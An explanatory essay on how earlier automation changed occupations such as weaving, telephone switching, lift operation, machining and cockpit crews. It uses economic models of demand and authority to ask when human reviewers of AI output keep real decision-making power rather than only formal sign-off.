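# How Professions Changed After Earlier Automation, and What That Suggests About Human Oversight of AI

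## How automation changes an occupation, and what authority means

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Over two centuries it has reached weaving, telephone switching, flying, bank counters, legal document review and the reading of medical scans. In most of these fields, people kept working beside the machines for decades, in occupations that changed in size, pay and daily tasks. Some workers kept making the important decisions, while others ended up approving decisions that a machine had in effect already made.

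The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a common safeguard against its mistakes is a person, such as a doctor who signs a report that a program drafted or an official who confirms a benefits decision. That person holds an oversight role, which is a job that consists of checking, approving or being able to stop what an automated system does. Economics has fairly simple models of whether such a job will exist and what it will pay, but working out whether the person in it will decide anything requires a theory of authority.

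### Tasks and jobs

A task is a piece of work within a job, such as counting cash or reading a scan. Economists usually study automation by task because machines rarely take over a whole job at once. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe a displacement effect, in which capital takes over tasks that labour used to perform. Automation also makes production cheaper, which can raise demand for the product and therefore for workers to do the remaining tasks. Workers can therefore keep their jobs even when machines take over some of their tasks.

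The historical record suggests that automation usually changes an occupation without eliminating it. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, followed the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 US census up to 2010 and found that most still existed in some form. Some had gone because people stopped wanting the service (boarding-house keepers) or because a newer technology made it obsolete (telegraph operators). Bessen attributes only one disappearance, that of lift operators, largely to automation. The count sets a low bar for survival, since an occupation that lost nine-tenths of its workers would still qualify. Bessen also expected partial automation to remain the rule for another ten or twenty years, but that forecast was based on what AI could not do in the late 2010s, so it is now weaker evidence than the count.

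German tax offices offer a recent example of the difference between automating tasks and eliminating jobs. The research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency scores each occupation by the share of its core tasks that a computer could already perform. Tax clerks score 100%, certified tax assistants 80%, tax advisers 62% and auditors 57%. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) showed such scores to a random selection of German tax advisers, who are the employers in this trade. The advisers raised their estimates of what machines could do, especially for the clerks and assistants, but changed neither their hiring plans nor their job postings. This is partly because the score gives every core task equal weight and measures only technical feasibility. The plans covered only the next few years, so the result is weak evidence about clerks' employment in 2040.

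### Prices, demand and the number of jobs

When a machine lets each worker produce more, the number of workers the industry needs depends on how much more its customers buy once the price drops. Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of demand (ε). If a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by 2%, ε is 2.

The employment effect follows in a few steps. Let L be the number of workers and A the output of each, so that total output is A × L. If competition pushes the price down to the labour cost of a unit, the price is w/A, where w is the wage. Let customers buy a quantity k × (price)^(−ε), where k is a constant. Output must equal purchases, so

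A × L = k × (w/A)^(−ε) = k × w^(−ε) × A^ε.

Dividing both sides by A gives

L = k × w^(−ε) × A^(ε−1).

If the wage stays fixed, multiplying output per worker by A therefore multiplies employment by A^(ε−1). Here is the result for an industry of 1,000 workers when output per worker doubles (A = 2) and the price halves.

| Elasticity of demand | Quantity sold | Employment multiplied by | Workers afterwards |
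|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 2^(−0.5) = 0.71 | 707 |
| 1 | twice as much | 2^0 = 1 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 2^0.5 = 1.41 | 1,414 |

The same machine can remove almost three jobs in ten or add four for every ten, depending on customer demand. Bank tellers are the usual example of automation adding jobs. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened many more branches, according to a World Economic Forum article (2016).

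The formula treats ε as a constant, but it changes greatly over long periods. Bessen's rough estimates for the United States put the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Elasticity falls because people have many uses for a good and value some of them more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy a first set of clothes and little else, so a lower price leads them to buy cloth for many new uses. Once they have bought enough for less valued uses too, such as curtains, further price cuts hardly increase sales. This is why employment in all three industries rose for decades alongside productivity, then fell while productivity kept rising.

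The formula also assumes that savings reach customers as lower prices, which weak competition or a regulated fee can prevent. It ignores rising incomes, rival products and foreign trade. Bessen's fuller model allows for some of these, but still overestimates American textile employment after 1995, when globalisation reduced it. The formula further assumes that each unit of output still needs some human labour. If a machine does the whole job, demand for the product may rise sharply without employing anyone in that occupation. Finally, the formula measures how many people work in an industry, but not who they are or what work they do.

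### What happens to the work that remains

The second half of Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework is the reinstatement effect, in which innovation also creates new tasks where people have the advantage over machines. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs that had emerged since 1970. This new work also tends to pay better, because it requires expertise that few people have yet. Checking an AI system's output is a new task of this kind, and the German tax advisers expected more work in compliance monitoring and in handling AI tools. But new tasks may not arrive as fast as old ones disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened in the United States over the three decades before their 2019 article.

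The old tasks that stay with people can also become more valuable. This argument goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 described production as a chain of steps in which one bad step ruins the whole. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the quality of the product is the qualities of all the steps multiplied together. If a job has ten steps, each done at a quality of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, the product has a quality of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If a machine then does nine of the steps at 0.99, the product reaches about 0.82. Before automation, a worker who improved the tenth step from 0.90 to 0.95 added about 0.02 to the quality of the product. Afterwards, the same improvement adds about 0.05, because less of it is lost to faults in the other nine steps.

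Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that the worker can now give one step the time that used to go to ten, and so will probably do it better. Labour income can therefore rise under partial automation. They conclude that the common exposure scores, which add up the automatable tasks, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

That picture is encouraging for human checkers, who often hold the last step in a chain, but *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) offers a counterargument. It models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as one block. A firm may then sensibly give AI a step that people do better, because AI already does the steps on either side. The paper's data fit this model, since AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. A human check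 in the middle of a long automated sequence therefore looks vulnerable to automation, even if the person is good at it.

Automation's effect on an occupation depends on which tasks it removes as well as how many. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) assumes that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that have not been automated. On that assumption, if automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it, pay rises and employment falls. If automation removes the difficult tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment grows and pay falls.

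Their main example compares two groups of American office workers whose jobs were heavily computerised. Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. For stock and inventory clerks, software took over the more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and left the counting and stocking of goods. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The pattern held across 303 occupations, when the difficulty of tasks was measured by how rare and specialised the words in their official descriptions are.

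The reason the number of accounting clerks fell is less certain. Autor and Thompson attribute the decline to a shortage of qualified people, but they acknowledge that demand may have grown too little as bookkeeping became cheaper, which corresponds to ε below 1 in the elasticity formula. Under either explanation, the distinction is useful for oversight roles. A reviewer who is left with the hard cases is scarce and expensive, while one who only has to press a button is easy to replace and plausibly in a poor position to say no.

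### How a profession holds its ground

In all these models, a firm can reassign tasks as it likes, but the law forbids this for some occupations. Here, a profession means an occupation whose members control entry and hold recognised rights to do certain work, usually through a licence. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott called the link between a profession and its work its jurisdiction, and described professions as constantly competing for it in the courts and legislatures, before the public, and in the workplace. Legal boundaries are clear and change slowly, but workplace boundaries are vague because assistants who spend years beside a professional pick up much of the work, regardless of the law. Abbott also described settlements short of full control, in which one group works under another, the two divide the field, or one keeps only the right to advise.

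A machine cannot hold a licence, so a licensed profession normally competes with the firm that owns the machine, or with a lower-paid occupation that can do the work using it. A licence helps protect the profession against both by keeping a human step in the process by law. It also keeps the entry requirement high after the work has become easier, which should soften the fall in pay that Autor and Thompson's theory would otherwise predict. Liability also helps keep a human in the process, because somebody has to answer for harm. A radiologist signs reports under a medical licence and can be sued over a missed tumour.

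Payment rules are less visible but can matter as much. German tax advisers need a licence to practise, and a market-wide schedule largely fixes their fees. When software makes their clerks faster, the client's bill stays roughly the same, so the price cut that the elasticity formula depends on doesn't happen. Brüll and colleagues found that advisers who saw the automation scores expected higher revenue and profit but almost no extra wage growth. They attribute the higher revenue and profit to clerks serving more clients. That may help explain why an occupation with a score of 100% persists. It also depends on there being more clients to serve. With fixed fees and no clients waiting, firms would employ fewer clerks as software made them faster.

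Licences, liability and fees protect a profession's right to do the work and sign it. The profession can keep that right long after it has stopped determining the result.

### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, which requires information, time, skill and the freedom to disagree. The distinction in this form comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), in which the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole ask when a boss who can overrule a subordinate at any time will actually do so.

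In their model the two face several possible projects that look identical until somebody studies them. At least one is bad enough that neither would pick blindly. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the effort this takes, g(E), grows ever more steeply as E rises. The subordinate learns it with probability e and then proposes a personal favourite. The superior's best project is worth B to the superior. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the superior on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the interests of the two agree. The superior can then expect

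E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E).

The first term covers cases in which the superior knows the facts and picks the best project, whatever the subordinate proposed. The second covers cases in which only the subordinate knows the facts. The superior then approves the proposal, because αB is more than the superior would get from doing nothing or guessing blindly. The superior could still refuse but has no good reason to, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

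How much a superior studies a proposal depends on the gain from studying it a little more. That gain is proportional to (1 − αe) × B, so it shrinks as the subordinate becomes more competent and trustworthy. Aghion and Tirole also show that superiors study each proposal less when they have too many subordinates or when the decision is urgent. When α is high enough, the superior approves without checking.

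Suppose a machine takes the subordinate's place and makes 100 recommendations a day, 90 of them right. The reviewer decides correctly in every case that he or she has time to study, and approves the rest. A reviewer who studies 80 cases will catch, on average, 8 of the 10 errors. If the employer cuts the time so that the reviewer can study only 10 cases, the reviewer will catch an average of 1 error and approve the other 9. The reviewer signs all 100 decisions either way. The hurried reviewer is not being careless, because rejecting a recommendation without studying it would be a mistake nine times out of ten.

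Suppose next that the reviewer has plenty of time but the machine improves and now gets 98 cases out of 100 right. Studying a case is now a fifth as likely to turn up an error. If the effort grows with the square of the number of cases studied, a reviewer who found it worthwhile to study 80 cases will now study only 16.

| | Machine errors per 100 | Cases studied | Errors caught | Errors let through |
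|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with time | 10 | 80 | 8 | 2 |
| Reviewer in a hurry | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Reviewer with time, better machine | 2 | 16 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The machine makes a fifth as many errors, but almost as many get through as before because the reviewer checks much less. The reviewer has saved a lot of effort and, by the logic of the model, has done nothing wrong. But the reviewer used to decide 80 cases and now decides 16, with the same title and the same right of refusal. A role is hollowed out when it keeps its formal authority but loses its real authority, and this one has already lost much of its real authority without anyone intending it.

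The arithmetic assumes that a wrong approval does about as much harm as a right one does good. If it does more than nine times as much, an uninformed reviewer should refuse everything from the first machine. Blanket approval therefore makes no sense where errors are catastrophic, unless someone else bears the harm. The analogy with a human subordinate also fails in one respect. Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in an overloaded boss, because subordinates who expect fewer vetoes put more work into finding good projects. A program that reads scans does not look harder because the radiologist is busy, so here the loss of control brings no such benefit.

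A low override rate is therefore hard to interpret. This rate, the share of a system's outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, is 1% in the table for the hurried reviewer and 0.3% for the one with the excellent machine. Aghion and Tirole point out that human subordinates also do not propose what they expect the boss to refuse. A superior who never says no may be powerless, or may deter unwelcome proposals so effectively that none are made.

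The reviewer in this model is rational and does not get worse at the job. Real reviewers are subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, so they would also miss some of the errors in the 80 cases they study. They also lose skill when a machine does the work that built or maintained it, which is called deskilling. In the model, deskilling means each case takes more effort to study, and if that effort doubles, a reviewer who used to study 80 cases will study 40.

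## Weavers, telephone operators and lift operators, 1820s to 1980s

Machines took over most of the work in weaving, telephone switching and lift driving before computers were common in workplaces. The effect on employment ranged from decades of growth to the near disappearance of the occupation.

### Weavers

The power loom came into use in American textile mills in 1814. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) reports that automation removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth over the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. One weaver could then make fifty times as much cloth, so jobs could grow only if production grew more than fiftyfold. Bessen estimates that Americans' consumption of cotton cloth grew about a hundredfold over the century, while output per worker in the cotton industry as a whole grew nearly thirtyfold. Ignoring imports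 and working hours, these figures suggest that the industry needed roughly three times as many workers at the end of the century as at the start.

Employment in American mills weaving cotton and man-made fibres later fell from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand, though imports explain some of it.

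Bessen attributes both the rise and the fall to the declining elasticity of demand for cloth. In a simple version of his model, customers buy a share e^(−p) of the cloth they would take if it were free, where p is the price and e is about 2.72. At each step in the table, output per worker doubles and the price halves.

| Price | Share of full demand sold | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 1,000 |
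| 2 | 14% | 3,695 |
| 1 | 37% | 5,021 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 4,139 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 2,658 |
| 0.125 | 88% | 1,506 |

The first halving of the price multiplies sales by more than seven. Each worker produces only twice as much as before, so employment nearly quadruples. By the last halving, most needs are already met and sales grow by 13%, so employment falls by 43%. Bessen proves that several other common demand curves also become less elastic as prices fall.

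A rival explanation is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer. Bessen objects that this doesn't explain why demand for cloth soared in the nineteenth century, when incomes were also rising. Prices also changed far more than incomes did. Between 1810 and 2011, real income per person in the United States rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold. His model closely fits the employment figures for textiles, steel and cars, although employment in the car industry peaked almost a century after employment in textiles. A fit to textiles alone would be weak evidence, because many curves can fit a single rise and fall.

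In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) found that much of the labour saving in nineteenth-century cotton weaving came from knowledge and skills that weavers acquired, rather than from inventions. Tending power looms was therefore skilled work, even though the looms did the weaving.

The evidence on pay, mainly from Britain, is much bleaker. The real wages of handloom weavers fell to about a quarter of their peak and then kept falling, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Hundreds of thousands still stayed in the trade. One reason seems to be that, although the factories paid better, they offered extremely poor conditions and little autonomy. Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) notes that the real wages of British cotton weavers more generally did not rise for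 decades, although cotton had become one of the country's largest industries. The economist David Ricardo at first expected machinery to help workers but later changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles.

### Telephone operators

Until the late 1910s, operators at AT&T, the main American telephone company, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almost all were young white women born in the United States, and in 1920 about 4% of working women in that group were operators. The work grew faster than the network because each new subscriber could call, and be called by, everyone already connected. Mechanical switching removed the operator from local calls. The caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses to equipment at the exchange that completed the circuit.

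AT&T's regional companies made this change one city or exchange at a time, so economists can measure its effects unusually well. In smaller cities, all subscribers usually moved to dialling at once, and the switch took a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not do so until March 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dates these changes from company records and local newspapers, and uses complete census returns from 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 cities that changed over by 1940 with almost 2,600 that did not. All of these cities had at most 100,000 people in 1920.

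The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% once a city had changed over, but the share of young women with jobs did not measurably fall in the cohorts that followed. The employment estimates are not quite precise enough to rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs, but the growth of other occupations also suggests that most of these women found work. Out of every 1,000 young women with jobs, about 15 fewer were operators, while 5 more were typists or secretaries and 8 more worked in restaurants. Women under 21 were more likely to end up in restaurant work, which paid less than operator work. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear drop in wages, though they could not rule out one of up to 10%.

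Employers seem to have created these jobs by finding new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed typists or secretaries before. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. Cheaper calls did not create these jobs in the way that cheaper cloth created weaving jobs. Telephone charges usually rose after a changeover, because AT&T used the cost of the equipment to justify higher rates to regulators. The reinstatement effect also depended on the wider economy. In the cities that suffered most at the start of the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after a changeover.

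The women who already worked as operators did worse. Most women changed their surname when they married, which makes them hard to follow from one census to the next, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a public genealogy website. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later, a fall of about a third after accounting for ordinary departures. Those over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among the women still working, the changeover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. The family trees cover only a minority of operators, although Feigenbaum and Gross reweight the sample to correct for this. They also infer pay from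 the typical earnings in each occupation, so they would miss pay cuts among women who stayed in the same occupation.

The occupation outlived the local switchboard. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The network was still growing, and people still had to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which were more complex than local calls and needed more experience. In 1920, more than two-thirds of operators were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, but by 1940 little more than a quarter were. This resembles Autor and Thompson's account of what happens when the easier tasks are automated, since the remaining work went to a more experienced group.

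### Lift operators

Automatic lifts arrived long before most operators lost their jobs. Push-button control goes back to 1886, according to *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, by the architectural historian Lee Gray in Elevator World, and lifts without operators were running in private houses and small apartment buildings by the early 1900s. Gray explains that busy buildings could not use these early lifts because they answered one call at a time, stopped level with the floor only if they travelled slowly, and required riders to open and close the doors themselves.

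In the mid-1920s the manufacturer Otis introduced a system that registered several calls and stopped for them in order. Owners had good reason to want it, since two apartment-house lifts running day and night needed four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year. Otis sold one version for passengers to work themselves and another for buildings that still wanted an operator. In the second version, the system stopped the car for each call and opened the doors, so the operator did little except press floor buttons and close the doors with a lever. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* explains that operators of older lifts could normally ignore a call, for example when the car was full. Operators in buildings with the new system therefore lost much of their control over the lift about a generation before most of them lost their jobs.

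By the early 1950s, lifts without operators could serve busy offices too. The Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011) identifies the Atlantic Refining building in Dallas as the first new office building to have them. Time's *Goods & Services* reported that Otis's electronic system cost only 2½% more to install than operator-run lifts.

Passengers were slower to accept the change. Gray said in an interview quoted by Gizmodo that some would step into an automatic lift, see that nobody was driving it and walk out. In 1954 the *New Yorker* reported that many new buildings with automatic lifts would employ operators until the owners thought tenants were ready to press the buttons themselves. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, which reprints that report, also describes how manufacturers tried to help riders by installing recorded voices that told them what to do. The operators of these lifts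 are an early example of people who stayed beside an automatic system largely to reassure the public. Their jobs depended on riders staying nervous and gave them little say over the machine.

Gizmodo treats a 1945 strike by New York's lift operators as the turning point. The strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes. It probably made automatic lifts more attractive to owners, but it cannot have been enough alone, because the city still had 35,000 operators in 1950. By November 1963 only 10,000 remained. The operators' union president gave both figures in a news report retold in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*. The Empire State Building's management was then about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, which implies a saving of about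 $6,000 a year for each job removed.

Operators had done more than drive the lift. Without them, some passengers became afraid of riding alone or with strangers, and a few newer buildings installed cameras so that the doorman could watch the cars. A small number of operators remain today. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* reports that New York's transit authority faced protests when it announced plans to reassign two dozen operators from five of its deepest underground stations.

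### Counting the occupations that disappeared

Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census with the 2010 classification and found that automation had largely eliminated only lift operators. Statisticians merge an occupation into a broader category when it becomes too small, so he also checked every title they had renamed or merged. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, another 32 occupations disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete. That leaves more than 230 that survived in some form.

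The surviving occupations include telephone operators and textile workers, though the number of textile workers collapsed. A job title can also outlast the work it once described, as "operator" did when operators stopped connecting local calls. Bessen accepts that partial automation can shrink an occupation, and gives the example of typesetters, who lost work to graphic designers once designers could lay out pages on a computer.

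The result also depends on what counts as automation. Bessen excludes self-service, such as the airport kiosk that shifts work from ticket agents to travellers, because somebody still does the work. By that standard a lift is a borderline case, since passengers now press the buttons that operators used to press, and so is a dial telephone. A stricter definition might leave no occupation in the automation column, while a looser one that included obsolescence would add telegraph operators and a few others.

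### The pace of change and the people already in the job

Telephone switching was a narrow, well-understood task, but it took decades to automate. Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the early 1890s, yet only 32% of the telephones in AT&T's network had dials in 1930 and 60% in 1940. AT&T converted the last ones in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) attributes the delay to the operators' central place in the business. Switching calls affected nearly everything else AT&T did, so the company had to adapt its other work and the technology to each other before it could begin automating. Even then, the machines were at first profitable only in larger markets.

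Workers could lose their jobs much faster. In December 1952, lift operators in Philadelphia told a newspaper that automatic lifts would not replace them for many years. By the union's figures, New York lost more than 70% of its operators between 1950 and 1963.

Telephone operators had some warning, at least in principle, because an exchange typically took two to three years to prepare for the changeover. Staff turnover was as high as 40% a year, according to AT&T's internal memos. If every operator had been equally likely to leave, only about a fifth to a third would have remained when the machines started. But many young women took the job for a short time, while others made it a career. A long notice period therefore gave the most help to women who would have left anyway. Operators over 25 were the most likely to have stayed and also the most likely to end up without work.

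## Machinists and flight crews: control of the automated machine, 1950s to 2026

Lift operators had little left to do once the car could stop itself at the right floor. Machinists and airline pilots were in a stronger position, because their machines could ruin an expensive part or kill hundreds of people if nobody stepped in. Managers took over planning the work, but machinists still often decided how the machine ran. Pilots kept the legal right to decide, though on a few flights it gave them little actual control.

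### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal into parts. Before automation, a machinist read the blueprint, planned the cuts and guided the tool with cranks and levers. He also chose how fast the machine turned and the feed, the rate at which the tool advances through the metal. These settings largely determine how long a job takes, so whoever chooses them controls the pace of work.

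*Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history first published in 1984, describes two ways of automating machinists' work. In record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, the machinist made the first part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat them and cut more parts like the first. Noble compares this to the later player pianos, which reproduced a pianist's actual performance. The tape captured the machinist's judgement about the order and depth of the cuts, even if he could not have explained it.

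Numerical control started from the drawing instead. A programmer described the part mathematically, calculated the cutting tool's path along up to five axes, and broke it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. The machine's controls read the code from a tape and turned it into electrical signals that moved the tool. Nobody had to make a part by hand first, but the programmer had to foresee every step. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) traces the method to a 1949 US Air Force contract with John Parsons, a maker of helicopter rotor blades, who passed most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

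Noble argues that numerical control won partly because managers wanted control of the shop floor. An engineer who had worked on both systems told him that record-playback left the machinist in charge of feeds, speeds and output, while numerical control put management in charge of them. At a demonstration of record-playback, one visitor asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do".

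Noble also gives more ordinary reasons for the choice of numerical control over record-playback. Record-playback could not make the most complex aircraft parts, and numerical control was expected to save more on templates and fixtures. The military spent at least $62 million on numerical control in the technology's first decade, and the Air Force paid for more than 100 of the machines. The aircraft industry would therefore probably have chosen numerical control whatever managers thought of machinists. Noble's argument about managers is more persuasive for simpler parts, since he estimates that record-playback could have handled more than 90% of metalworking. A specialist in numerical control rejected the argument in a letter to The New York Review of Books, saying it did not fit the machine tool industry.

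### Who controlled the machine in the workshop

Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, set out the best-known theory of this kind of change in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that employers separate the planning of work from its execution. Managers gather the workers' knowledge in an office and send back simple instructions that lower-paid, more easily replaced workers can follow. Numerical control was one of his main examples of this deskilling. He accepted that machinists could have learned to program the machines, but thought employers divided the job because dividing it was cheaper.

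Many managers did hope for this result. At the toolmaker Brown and Sharpe, managers told Noble that the whole purpose was to remove the operator from the process. But tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes. John Glavin, who ran a $300,000 boring mill at Westinghouse, once had a tape with 80 positions that skipped the fortieth. A corrected tape would have taken about two hours, so he put in the missing step himself. After another programming error threw a two-pound drill fifty feet across the shop, narrowly missing him, he decided to learn how the tapes worked. Several firms that had tried less-skilled operators later raised the pay or grade of the job.

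Many of the machines had an override dial, which let the operator slow the feed for a rough casting or a worn tool. Operators also used it to set their own pace. At Brown and Sharpe they turned the dials down to 70%, and managers responded by programming the machines at 130% of the pace they wanted, so a machine with its dial at 70% ran at 91% of the intended pace. Some firms locked the dials, but the quality of the parts suffered. The machinists had lost much of their formal authority over the work, but they kept some control in practice because production depended on their corrections.

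Noble concluded that Braverman had tended to mistake what managers intended for what happened. Later evidence on skill supports Noble. Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, used American wage surveys to track 57 machining jobs and found that thirty years of numerical control had lowered average skill by about 1% or not measurably. *Marx, Machines, and Skill* (1990) suggests that the deskilling thesis may treat some short-term trends as long-term ones.

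However, an average skill level does not show who plans the work. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised the US Congress, studied this in 1984 by visiting seven small machine shops and three large manufacturers. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* reports that owners of the small shops could now manage with less skill overall but still needed some highly skilled people. Programmers had taken over much of the planning. Highly skilled machinists generally disliked the new machines unless they had become involved in programming.

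The machines did not require this division of labour. Noble compared a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which made similar products on the same types of computer-controlled machine. Operators at Lynn were not allowed to edit programs, so if a program failed on the night shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine would probably stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, operators rewrote programs as they saw fit, and a programmer approved the corrected tape before it went into the library. The Norwegian workers had a powerful union, formal agreements on new technology and training in programming. Noble acknowledges that the factory was unusual even for Norway, so the case shows that such an arrangement was possible but is weak evidence of how common it was.

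American unions occasionally won similar rights. In 1961 an arbitrator ruled that General Motors could not take the programming of a simple numerically controlled drill away from its toolmakers, because they had always planned such work. The same union later failed to keep control of similar programming at Ford.

Keeping some control of the machine did not protect machinists' jobs. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* finds that the industries most exposed to computer-controlled tools between 1970 and 2010 became more productive and cut production jobs, although union members avoided these losses.

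### From five people in the cockpit to two

In the 1950s, an airliner on a long ocean route could have five people in the cockpit. Two were pilots, and new equipment gradually took over the work of the other three.

| Crew member | Main work | What replaced it | Airlines stopped needing the role on most new aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sending and receiving Morse messages | Voice radio that pilots could use themselves | By the late 1950s |
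| Navigator | Working out the position from stars and radio signals | Doppler radar and inertial navigation | By the 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Managing engines, fuel and electrical systems | Automatic controls and computer displays | During the 1980s |

When cockpit crews shrank from five people to two, airlines had to fly two and a half times as many hours to keep the same number of cockpit jobs. Air travel grew by far more than that, which created a great deal of work for pilots but did not help navigators who could not become pilots.

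The flight engineer's job lasted longest, partly because American pilots' unions defended it. Boeing designed the 737 for two crew members, but United Airlines, which received its first in 1968, had to fly it with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted a third person in case a pilot fell ill or the workload became too heavy. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* maintains that two-person crews became acceptable only after rigorous testing.

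In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approved the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 for two pilots. The dispute reached the White House in 1981, when the government agreed with ALPA to set up a three-member panel, the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981), to avert a walkout. The president also asked the panel about the planned Boeing 757 and 767. After four months the panel concluded that safety did not require a third crew member on the DC-9-80. *For the record (4)*, in The Christian Science Monitor, described this conclusion as a blow to the union. Both new Boeings entered service with two pilots.

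Airline accident rates fell in the following decades, which suggests that the unions had overstated the danger. The fall does not prove that the third person had contributed nothing, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved.

### What kept pilots in command

Both remaining pilots had legal protection that machinists lacked. American rules give the captain final authority over the operation of the aircraft and allow the captain to break other flight rules to the extent an emergency requires. Airlines cannot replace pilots with cheaper, less skilled operators, because everyone at the controls needs a licence and a qualification for that type of aircraft. One machinist told OTA that moving to a numerically controlled machine was like walking a DC-3 pilot over to a 747, though the law would have required the pilot to train for the 747 first.

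Airline pilots also keep training throughout their careers, typically returning to a simulator every six to twelve months to practise engine failures and other emergencies they may never meet in the air. They can also learn from incident reports. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Airlines and manufacturers can therefore learn about confusing equipment before it causes a crash.

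Pilots can also overrule most of the automation immediately, for instance by pressing a button on the controls to disconnect the autopilot. However, the flight computers on an Airbus normally block commands that would stall the aircraft. Pilots don't need a manager's permission to take over, and because they are on board, they have a strong reason to do so when something looks wrong.

### Bainbridge's "ironies of automation"

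These protections depend on a person still being able to do the job when the automation fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned whether people could in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that automation can make problems with the human operator worse.

She began with the designers, who automate because they consider people unreliable. But designers also make mistakes, which can become a major source of trouble. They also leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, and the resulting job may be an arbitrary collection that nobody designed for a person to do well.

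One of those tasks is to take over when the machine fails. People lose manual skill without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. A takeover also calls for more skill than normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong. More recently, researchers have reported signs of skill loss among doctors who use AI.

Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge that people gain by controlling the process and seeing the results. Bainbridge observed that the first people to monitor automated plants had learned by running them manually. Their successors would not have that experience, so a system might work well for years by relying on skills that new operators were no longer learning.

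Even an expert needs to know what the process is currently doing to control it. In manually controlled plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

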